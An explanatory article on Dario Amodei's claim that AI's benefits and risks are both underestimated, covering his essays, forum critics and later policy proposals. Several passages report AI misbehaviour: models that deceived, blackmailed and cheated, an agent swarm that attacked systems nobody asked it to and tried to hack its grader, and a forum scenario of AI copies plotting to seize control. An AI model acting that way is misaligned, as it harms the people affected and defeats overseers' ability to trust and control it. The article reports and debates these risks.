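# Dario Amodei's claim that both the benefits and the risks of AI are underestimated

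## The sentence and the essay it opens

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He has a doctorate in biophysics, worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff. According to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Dario Amodei*, the founders left OpenAI over concerns about its direction and AI safety. Anthropic sells its models and studies how to make AI models safe. One example of this research is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to look inside a model and work out why it does what it does. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that Anthropic had funded this work from early on, although it had no commercial value for about four years.

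In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that AI could do. Its title comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. In the essay's first paragraph he writes that he thinks "most people are underestimating just how radical the upside of AI could be" and also that "most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be".

"The upside" means the benefits AI could bring if people develop it safely and use it well. Amodei does not specify the risks in this sentence, and the word can cover many kinds. Catastrophic risk is a broad term for very large harms, most of which would fall short of extinction. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. Amodei uses "could" in both halves of the sentence to describe how good and how bad the outcomes might get, and he gives no probability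 for either.

Amodei wrote the sentence to correct the impression that he is a pessimist or "doomer", a usually dismissive label for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. He says people think this because he talks so much about risks. One of his main reasons for working on the risks is that he sees them as "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. If that is right, anyone who underrates the benefits also underrates how much would be lost if safety failed. "Only" seems too strong, though, because later in the essay he names other obstacles, including corruption, weak institutions and slow clinical trials.

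The essay went online on Friday 11 October 2024. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic CEO Channels His Inner Altman to Envision AI's Promise* (2024), posted on Wednesday 16 October, follows The Verge in dating the essay to "on Friday". Quartz also gives Friday, and Axios (2024), in a newsletter of 17 October, gives "last weekend". Daily Maverick (2024) gives 24 October, which must be a mistake, since other outlets had discussed the essay more than a week earlier.

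### Why he had said little about the benefits

Although Amodei thinks highly of AI's benefits, he has been reticent about them. He gives four reasons, which he labels leverage, the perception of propaganda, grandiosity and "sci-fi" baggage.

The leverage argument is that effort makes more difference when it goes toward AI's risks than toward its benefits. Powerful market forces drive the development of AI, so the basic technology and many of its benefits will probably arrive whatever any one person says, unless the risks derail everything. Another speech praising medical AI changes very little. But the risks are not fixed in advance, and "our actions can greatly change their likelihood". Someone with limited time and public attention therefore does more good by focusing on the risks, even if the benefits are just as large.

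Amodei writes that "many (not all)" of the benefits seem inevitable. He later describes very fast growth in poor countries as a dream scenario that will not happen by default, and he says people will have to fight for AI that favours democracy. If advocacy has the most leverage where outcomes are not settled, these benefits deserve it too. He does not say this, but he comes close when he explains why he is writing. He says that fear is one kind of motivator, but that people also need hope and something to fight for.

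Amodei worries that an AI company praising AI looks like propaganda, as if it is selling something or distracting people from the harms. He also says that too much "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting one's own investments, is bad for the soul. Press coverage bore out his worry about appearances. Quartz and eDiscovery Today both discussed the essay alongside Anthropic's search for new funding, which eDiscovery Today put at $7 billion. The Verge Today (2024) found a 14,000-word utopian manifesto out of step with a company known for sober risk assessment. The commercial motive is a good reason to look for support beyond Amodei's word, though it does not make his forecasts false.

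Amodei objects to the grandiosity of AI leaders who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thinks it is dangerous to imagine companies shaping the world on their own, or to treat practical technical goals as religious ones. Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* observed that he then "goes pretty big himself", but Axios found him humble compared with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had posted a similar manifesto the month before.

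Amodei's point about science fiction bears most directly on the sentence, because in it he offers a reason why people underrate the upside. He says the small community that discusses radical AI futures tends to talk about uploaded minds, space exploration and cyberpunk. He objects that the tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable, puts most people off, and makes the claims feel unreal. He does not dispute that such technologies are possible.

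Amodei expected to keep talking mostly about risks, and in January 2026 he published a sequel about them, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed.

### Powerful AI and what limits it

Amodei finds the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) imprecise and full of hype, so he writes of "powerful AI" instead and defines it by a list of properties. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do anything a remote worker can do through text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies,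 each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

All his forecasts cover the five to ten years after such a system arrives. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer, and he set the question aside. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that four years earlier AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Programming is one of the fields in his definition, and the one where the change is easiest to see.

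Amodei rejects two views of how much a country of geniuses could do. One is that it would transform the world within seconds or days, as intelligence builds on itself. The other is that it would add very little, because real-world data or social factors already limit progress. To find a position between them, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots hardly help. In the same way, he wants to ask how much extra intelligence would help with each task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

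He lists five things that can run short or stand in the way:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
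- Some systems are chaotic. Small errors grow exponentially in them, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- Humans impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. An aligned AI, one that pursues what its developers and users intend, would respect them. With a misaligned one, Amodei notes, "we're back to talking about risks".
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

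Most of these limits loosen with time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects the limits to constrain AI badly at first, and expects AI to find ways around most of them later. He applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI, which he thinks will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because the other limits remain.

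### The biology case

Amodei develops the argument most fully for biology, a field in which he once did research. He describes powerful AI as a virtual biologist that would design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new methods of measurement. This is his answer to the many biologists who doubt that AI can help much because they think of it as a tool that can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data.

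Amodei's central claim is that a very small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He means broad tools and techniques such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing, new kinds of microscope and mRNA vaccines. He puts the rate at about one major discovery a year and thinks these discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. He guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. At ten a year, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 major discoveries, which would take human biologists 50 to 100 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

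The tenfold figure rests on his belief that a larger number of talented researchers would make these discoveries faster. He gives several reasons. The same few researchers often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come years earlier: biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects often started small, so money alone does not explain them. Many of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so teams could pursue them at the same time.

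This is suggestive but falls well short of a measurement. Amodei gives no source for the rate of one a year or for the share of progress, and he hedges both with "perhaps" and "arguably". The repeated success of a few researchers could also have other causes, since a scientist who makes one great discovery tends to get better funding and students for the next.

Amodei estimates a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because experiments take time, some discoveries must wait for others, and hardware rarely works on the first try. If a treatment needs four successive rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months, it will take two years however clever its designers are, although a thousand teams could develop a thousand treatments in that time. This is why Amodei can be open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years and yet very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.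 Both imply a rate at least a hundred times the present one, but a single year is too short for many steps that must happen one after another.

Amodei grants that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, which look like the obvious objection to his timeline, but he attributes much of the delay to weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to detect so small an effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines plainly worked. If AI produces drugs with large effects, he thinks each could realistically take about a year from start to finish, which leaves time for a few attempts within the period. This depends on whether the new drugs would work that well.

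### The predictions, and where he is less sure

For cancer, he thinks reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases are possible. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. Compressing a century of the present trend into a shorter time would therefore not be enough to reach his figure, and he looks to drugs that target cancer at its earliest stage and to treatments tailored to each tumour's genome.

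He also predicts that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, and he regards a second doubling as "on trend". The analogy is weak, as he partly concedes, because the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing itself. He mentions drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. Even if a similar treatment for humans arrived on schedule, nobody could confirm within ten years that people were living to 150.

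He also predicts that AI will help prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, and cure most mental illness. eDiscovery Today's summary of the essay also lists uploading minds to the cloud, but Amodei doesn't expect that within his five-to-ten-year period.

Amodei says it is "hard to overestimate" how much these changes would surprise everyone outside the small group who expected powerful AI. He gives the example of the thousands of American economists and policy experts who debate how to keep Social Security and Medicare solvent, when curing most diseases would completely change their calculations. He cites no survey of what people expect.

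He is more cautious about poor countries, because economies depend on human decisions and are hard to predict. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for growth is 20% a year across the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies once sustained about 10%. He says 20% would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where annual output is about $2,000 per person, to China's current level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure in 2024 was roughly $13,000, so catching up would take about ten years, the end of his range, and population growth would make it take longer.

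Amodei's confidence drops again when he turns to democracy. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI favours democracy and peace in the way it favours health, and he worries that it will give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the supply chain for advanced chips, deny those chips to adversaries, and share the benefits of AI with countries that side with it. Even so, he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

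He finds work the hardest subject to predict. He argues that people will stay employed at first, because if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and expands to fill their time. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this is no longer true and the present economic system no longer makes sense. He thinks a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer. He says the brevity of this part of the essay reflects "a lack of clear answers".

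## What the essay says about risk, and what forum critics made of it

Of the roughly 14,000 words in *Machines of Loving Grace*, about 1,770 deal with things that could go wrong. That is an eighth of the essay. A rough count of the passages in which Amodei discusses risk gives these figures:

| Passage | Words (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Opening paragraph, with the sentence about underestimating both | 120 |
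| Rest of the introduction: why he usually talks about risks, and why people also need hope | 150 |
| Aside on unaligned AI | 13 |
| People who refuse AI's benefits and fall behind | 200 |
| War, autocracy and the coalition of democracies | 700 |
| Humans losing their economic value | 500 |
| Closing reminder that everyone must help prevent the risks | 20 |
| Footnote on how much change society can absorb | 65 |

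A looser count, which took in inequality and his hopes for democracy inside autocratic countries, would reach about a sixth.

Amodei discusses autocracy and work in some detail. He calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and proposes a strategy against it. On work, he considers what might replace wages once people can no longer earn them. One possibility he suggests is an economy run by AI systems, which would distribute resources to people based on judgments that ultimately derive from human values. He warns that exploitative outcomes are also possible. He also worries that people who reject AI might sink into a "dystopian underclass", though he suspects this problem will fade.

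Amodei discusses misalignment in 13 words, a bracketed aside saying that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". He does not say how developers would align a country of geniuses, how likely they are to fail, or what would happen if they did. He also leaves out terrorists and criminals who might use AI to make weapons.

Amodei says in the essay's second paragraph that he will sketch what the world might look like "if everything goes right". His critics in October 2024 mostly understood this, but they argued about whether the premise made sense and whether ordinary readers would still remember it when they reached the part about curing cancer.

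### Assuming a can opener

In *AI #86*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei "assumes a can opener", meaning that he assumes AI will be aligned. The phrase comes from an old joke about an economist stranded on an island with tinned food and no way to open it, who begins, "Assume a can opener."

Zvi liked the essay overall and had no objection to the exercise, but he worried that readers would take the result for a baseline forecast. He himself expected that people would not solve alignment by default. He found the assumption that humans control powerful AI strangest in the part on democracy, where Amodei asks whether democrats or autocrats will prevail. The answer depends on how humans got that control. For example, AI that obeys whoever operates it would be as useful to a dictator as to a parliament, but AI that refuses to help with repression would be less useful to the dictator.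 Amodei never says which kind he means, and Zvi thought he relied on incompatible solutions to alignment in different places.

Zvi quotes a harsher comparison by Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Habryka likened Amodei to someone who looks forward to using nuclear explosions for light shows, precision cutting and aircraft propulsion, when nobody has any idea how to shape an explosion. Habryka argued that discussing how big the explosion could be reveals little about how good the outcome could be. He also accused Amodei of forecasting enormous progress in alignment without explaining where it would come from. That accusation goes too far, because Amodei describes what might follow if alignment works and does not predict that it will. But that is a large condition, and without some idea of how likely it is, a reader cannot tell how much of the upside to expect.

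Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, complained that Amodei had swept an "intractable" alignment problem "into almost a footnote". The aside is indeed shorter than most of Amodei's actual footnotes. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch disputed that the problem is intractable. He gave a 97% chance that the control problem is solvable in principle, and a 25% chance that nobody ever solves it. He defended the essay as a necessary answer to the question "What future are we fighting for?" and thought its most important readers were the people building AI, though he agreed that it was not the best reading for someone writing laws about AI.

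Zvi found a 75% chance of success reasonable if the problem is tractable, but he thought 97% for tractability was absurd. He noted that Anthropic had expressed much more uncertainty. Critch's argument for having a vision holds up whatever the right number is. But Critch's own estimate leaves a one-in-four chance that the essay's main condition is never met, and Amodei gives no such figure.

In *Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, a LessWrong user asked what humans would do if they lived in a datacenter run by less intelligent beings. The user supposed that some might plan carefully and take control of the world outside. The analogy depends on AI systems having a human wish for freedom, and alignment researchers are trying to build systems without it. But it does illustrate the risk Amodei sets aside, since a million copies of a hostile genius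 could plan together.

### The missing word "extinction"

Some LessWrong users questioned Amodei's candour as well as his premise. One commenter called the essay a "heavily filtered" version of his beliefs and reported that neither "extinction" nor "disempowerment" appeared anywhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's own. The commenter found "existential" and "existentially" only three times, once in a description of another organisation's work and once as a label in a paper. Anthropic wrote instead about "catastrophic" risk, which the commenter thought most readers would take to include far smaller harms, such as $100 million in damage. OpenAI, by contrast, mentioned extinction in the second paragraph of its page on Superalignment, its project to control AI much smarter than people.

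The commenter suspected a commercial motive. Amodei had written at length about poverty, health and meaning for a general audience, while his company, which sells AI, had published nothing comparable on the danger of human extinction.

Another user replied with two documents. In written testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, Amodei mentioned existential risk as a serious possibility. He had also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both documents are on other organisations' websites, so they do not contradict the word count, but they show that Amodei had not hidden his view. If the count was accurate, the remaining criticism is that his company did not describe the danger to its own readers in the same words.

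Others defended the essay. One pointed to the opening, where Amodei says how much he worries about risks and then sets out his premise. Another argued that writing for the general public leaves little room for nuance or very strange ideas, and that opponents exploit whatever nuance a writer includes. The original critic replied that this might explain one essay, but not the same pattern in everything Anthropic had published. That reply is fair, because the premise "if everything goes right" applies only to this essay.

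An Anthropic employee said that, as far as they knew, everything in the essay honestly reflected what Amodei believed. The employee claimed no special insight into his opinions, but had seen nothing inside the company that conflicted with the essay, and did not think it dishonest to leave out the wilder possibilities. The employee had obvious reasons to defend Amodei, but also criticised the essay. The first critic had doubted that Amodei would soon write as thorough an account of the existential dangers. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers 15 months later, and Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged it entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

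### The entente

Amodei's proposal for countering autocracy drew the most detailed criticism. He calls it the "entente strategy", after the title of a paper that RAND was about to publish. A coalition of democracies would first gain a lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by controlling the supply of chips and "scaling quickly". It would then use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports the coalition (the carrot). He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to fight a stronger opponent. At best, he thinks, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have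 won.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied within days. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he reads "scaling quickly" as a race to build AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. If the West races, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides would lose control to the AGI as soon as either one built it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

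Tegmark's argument depends on his claim that AGI will arrive before we know how to control it. He notes that forecast dates for AGI had moved closer, with the forecasting site Metaculus putting a weak version at 2027, while alignment had turned out harder than many researchers expected. He says much of what companies call alignment is training chatbots not to say harmful things, which is different from giving them good goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools. He describes research on controlling such hybrids as extremely primitive, and challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling one. These are good reasons to doubt that control will come in time, but they do not prove that it will come too late, and Tegmark presents the claim as his judgment of the field.

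A commenter under Tegmark's post probably identified why Tegmark and Amodei disagree. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50 to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it. With odds like those, a race could look sensible even to someone who took loss of control seriously. Tegmark's point about cutting corners counts against this reasoning, because a race would itself raise the chance of catastrophe.

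Tegmark wants governments to promote "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards. He wants makers of AGI to offer numerical safety guarantees before they deploy it, similar to the rule that regulators accept a jet engine only if its failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, and would then press other countries to follow.

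Tegmark calls the potential of tool AI "dramatically underrated", so he accepts a version of both halves of Amodei's sentence. He disagrees with Amodei about whether the benefits require powerful AI. Amodei's biology forecast depends on his virtual biologist, and if Amodei is right about that, tool AI would bring the cures more slowly. Tegmark accepts the delay and says beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* was also linked on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk also write. The link drew one comment, about who had written the piece.

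The entente faces a second difficulty even if alignment succeeds. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global risks whom Zvi quotes, pointed out that rivals who learned of a plan to make them permanently inferior might not give up, and could instead try to negotiate or respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and blockades. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, called the rhetoric naive and counterproductive. Amadori adds in a later LessWrong post, *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, that the losing side would have a reason to attack with all its forces before the coalition's lead became decisive. Amodei concedes that the strategy would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the carrot and the stick. He describes the position of adversaries once the coalition is stronger, but not what they might do in the dangerous period before that.

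### Too tame or too fast

Some of the same critics thought Amodei had understated the benefits too. One LessWrong commenter complained that Amodei treats AI as if it would stay slightly above the best humans for five to ten years, when nothing obvious would stop it from becoming far smarter and more numerous. The commenter wanted forecasts of energy and industrial production, because much more energy and better computers would make many other problems easier. The commenter expected that if AI surpassed top human experts in 2027, a civilisation going as fast as possible could produce more than ten billion times today's energy by 2035.

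That would be about a million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so most of the collectors would have to be in space. The commenter also mentioned a factor of 10^15 as the level of a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's whole output. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10^13 times what humanity now uses, so this figure is about 50 times too high. This error does not affect the main objection, that Amodei gives little reason to expect AI progress to level off where he needs it to.

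The closest Amodei comes to giving a reason is his view that the other limits will weaken the effect of AI that builds better AI. The commenter objected that AI systems would put far more thought into each of those limits than all of civilisation has so far, and that it is hard to be confident they would find no way round them. Another user drew on Amodei's own claim that a few broad tools drive most progress in biology. If so, the user argued, AI should look for such tools in other fields too, and very small machines or capable robots could then speed up the experiments that Amodei expects to be slow.

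In a footnote, Amodei anticipates readers who will find his forecast "pretty tame". He tells them to "touch grass" (spend more time in the real world) and adds that tameness is good for society because people can absorb only so much change at once. Matthew Barnett, also quoted by Zvi, objected that a forecaster should say what is likely, not what would be good for society to hear. He did not accuse Amodei of dishonesty, but he thought the statements about economic growth were probably inaccurate. Someone replied that the essay describes a good future and does not predict one. Amodei's wording supports both readings. He calls his claims "predictions" and says he means them earnestly, but he labels 20% growth in poor countries a "dream scenario", though that figure would be too low if Barnett is right.

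Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, suggested reading the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do if the biggest risks were gone. This reading removes much of the conflict, but it does not explain why change would stay slow enough for society to absorb. A LessWrong user asked how such a tame future fits with Amodei's belief that powerful market forces make AI inevitable. Demand would hardly fall for a technology that was solving most human problems, so someone would have to slow it down on purpose, and Amodei does not say who.

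The Anthropic employee suggested several answers. Alignment methods that work on a system slightly smarter than people may fail on a much smarter one, and finding better methods could take years. The politicians in charge of the leading project may not want very strange things to happen quickly. AI might also help rival countries agree on a slower pace. Even so, the employee saw a 50 to 60% chance of uploaded minds and energy use on the scale of a whole star system, or something similarly extreme, within a decade of the first powerful AI. The employee accepted that Amodei should have made the conditions of his prediction clearer, given possible underestimates and a hidden assumption of deliberate slowdown, but did not accept that Amodei had assumed alignment away.

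Zvi quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as saying, by contrast, that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws will hold progress back more than Amodei expects. Amodei had already named Cowen in a footnote as a careful thinker who took this concern seriously. The writer T. Greer also doubted that new technology could produce economic gains within five to ten years. Zvi thought that people who raise this concern mostly fail to grasp what powerful AI would be.

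Nobody could settle this dispute by observation in October 2024, because the AI that Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" did not exist yet. If Cowen is right, people who expect modest benefits over the next decade are closer to the truth than Amodei believes, whereas the LessWrong commenters' view implies that Amodei himself underestimates how radical the benefits could be.

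## How Amodei and Anthropic paired benefits and risks in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic discussed AI's benefits and dangers together well before Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, and said it was not confident the change would go well. Amodei's essay added detail about the benefits, and in 2025 he used them to answer people who called him a doomer. That summer he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the label made him angry. His father had died of an illness that became far easier to cure a few years later, so he felt he understood very well the value of faster medical progress.

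In May 2025, Amodei included both benefits and risks in one forecast for Axios: medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year, and a fifth of people have no job. At an Axios event that September, he gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly. That figure covers every kind of very bad outcome, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

### The Adolescence of Technology

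Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his long essay on the risks, on 26 January 2026. The essay starts with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei describes the 2024 essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already reached adulthood, while the new one is about getting there.

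He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. They can take ten mental steps for each one of ours. A national security adviser would have five worries:

- Autonomy: the newcomers may have hostile goals of their own and the means to dominate everyone else. This is the danger of misalignment.
- Misuse for destruction: if they follow anyone's instructions, terrorists could use them.
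- Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a rogue company could control them and overturn the balance of power.
- Economic disruption: even peaceful newcomers could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- Indirect effects: the new technology they produce could change the world too fast for it to stay stable.

In 2024 Amodei had said that most people underestimate the risks. He now singles out American policymakers and says some of them deny that AI poses any risk. He says AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions by 2025 and 2026, even though the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He partly blames this complacency on people who shared his concern. He thinks some of the least sensible of them dominated the debate when worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that their religious tone and extreme demands made a backlash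 inevitable.

Misalignment, which got 13 words in the 2024 essay, now comes first. Amodei rejects two views of it. One is that a trained AI can't go rogue, any more than a robot vacuum cleaner can. He answers that AI models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated, and that training a model is closer to growing something than to building it.

Others think catastrophe is inevitable. They argue that a model trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power in general, because power helps with almost all of them. It will then seek power in the real world, at the expense of humans. Amodei thinks they mistake a neat story for proof. Their argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from their training text.

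Amodei argues that models behave in strange ways for many reasons, and that some of this behaviour will be both persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat the other players. His position does not depend on any particular scenario. He disagrees that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", but calls it a real risk with a measurable probability.

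### How far the essay answered the critics

The 2024 forum critics had complained that Amodei wrote at length about cures and hardly at all about extinction. He answered that complaint in a later essay, which at 20,000 words is longer than the one on benefits. In it he writes plainly of AI systems that might "exterminate humanity" and covers terrorists, whom he had left out before. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

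Critics who think an AI takeover is likely were less satisfied. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Amodei seems to dismiss the belief that the risk is very high as "doomerism". Greenblatt granted that some people who hold this belief are sensational and unreasonable, but said that some who think the risk is low are too, and that neither group discredits the belief. He thought it dangerous to answer the weakest opponents, especially when the person answering runs an AI company and wants to reassure the world about its conduct. Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI much higher than Amodei appears to.

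The objection is sound. Amodei defines doomerism as a belief that doom is inevitable, or as a quasi-religious way of thinking about it. A researcher who puts the chance of takeover at 60% because of how models behave in tests fits neither description. Amodei's argument against "first principles" doesn't apply to that researcher either, because the estimate isn't derived from them.

Readers also disputed his reply to the power-seeking argument. A commenter under Zvi's review wrote that Amodei is wrong to call the single-minded pursuit of a goal a hidden assumption, because it is a conclusion people have argued for carefully. The commenter added that an AI could have very complicated goals and still pursue them ruthlessly. Anthropic's finding about personas comes from present models, so it can't show how models that are much more capable will behave, but it does weaken any argument that claims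 to know this in advance.

Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. Zvi joked that this relies on humanity's history of pulling through at the last minute, like Inspector Clouseau or Buffy the Vampire Slayer, and then pointed out that Amodei's company is called Anthropic. The pun is on anthropic reasoning, which is about what observers can infer from their own existence. Only a civilisation that has survived can look back on its history, so its record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

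How much Amodei says about the dangers also depends on the occasion. In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh interviewed him about scaling, profits, China, and whether regulation would destroy AI's benefits, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, found that the conversation played down catastrophic and existential risk and contained almost nothing about alignment. Amodei is only partly responsible for this, because an interviewer chooses many of the topics.

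### Strict tests for AI, faster approval for medicines

In January 2026 Amodei wanted only limited rules, and said that stronger ones would need stronger evidence of imminent danger. By June he thought there was enough evidence. *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage the most capable models could do to computer security. Amodei expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after.

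Amodei compares AI with aircraft, which cannot legally fly in the United States until they pass safety tests. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and wants safeguards against political favouritism. He thinks governments may need harsher measures if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

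Amodei wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, which regulators designed on the assumption that most candidates fail. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests, or computer-generated comparison groups in place of some patients. He writes that "the last thing we want" is for AI's benefits to be slowed "while its risks loom large".

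This is a change from 2024, when he blamed weak drugs for much of the delay in clinical trials and thought effective ones might get through in about a year. He still expects drugs with large effects to move faster, but he now says that without reform AI will overload the system. A seven-year approval would use up most of the five to ten years in which he expects the compressed 21st century to take place.

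Amodei wants strict rules for AI and looser ones for medicine. He argues that AI creates new dangers nobody has experience with, while drug regulators have plenty of experience but move too slowly. The distinction is less clear in biology, where knowledge that helps design a treatment may also help design a weapon. His proposal addresses this by testing the AI model itself for biological danger, so the drug agency would have to judge only the drug.

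Amodei also thinks AI could bring both very fast growth and extreme inequality, so he proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for companies that keep their staff and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. He says he warns about job losses so that people can prepare, and denies trying to be a "prophet of doom".

### Pacing the frontier

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. He begins with his father again, and adds that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", whereas in 2024 he counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI. He then turns to the risks, and says that he and his colleagues have grappled with "this duality of risk and benefit" since they founded Anthropic.

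Two things had changed Amodei's mind about speed. First, AI had become good enough at building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

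Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from present models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

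Amodei's family history seems to be a reason to move fast. If AI will cure most diseases, more people will die with each year of delay, and he knows this better than most. He still accepts a delay of a year or two to protect the benefits that come afterwards. Tegmark reasoned the same way in 2024, but accepted a much longer wait.

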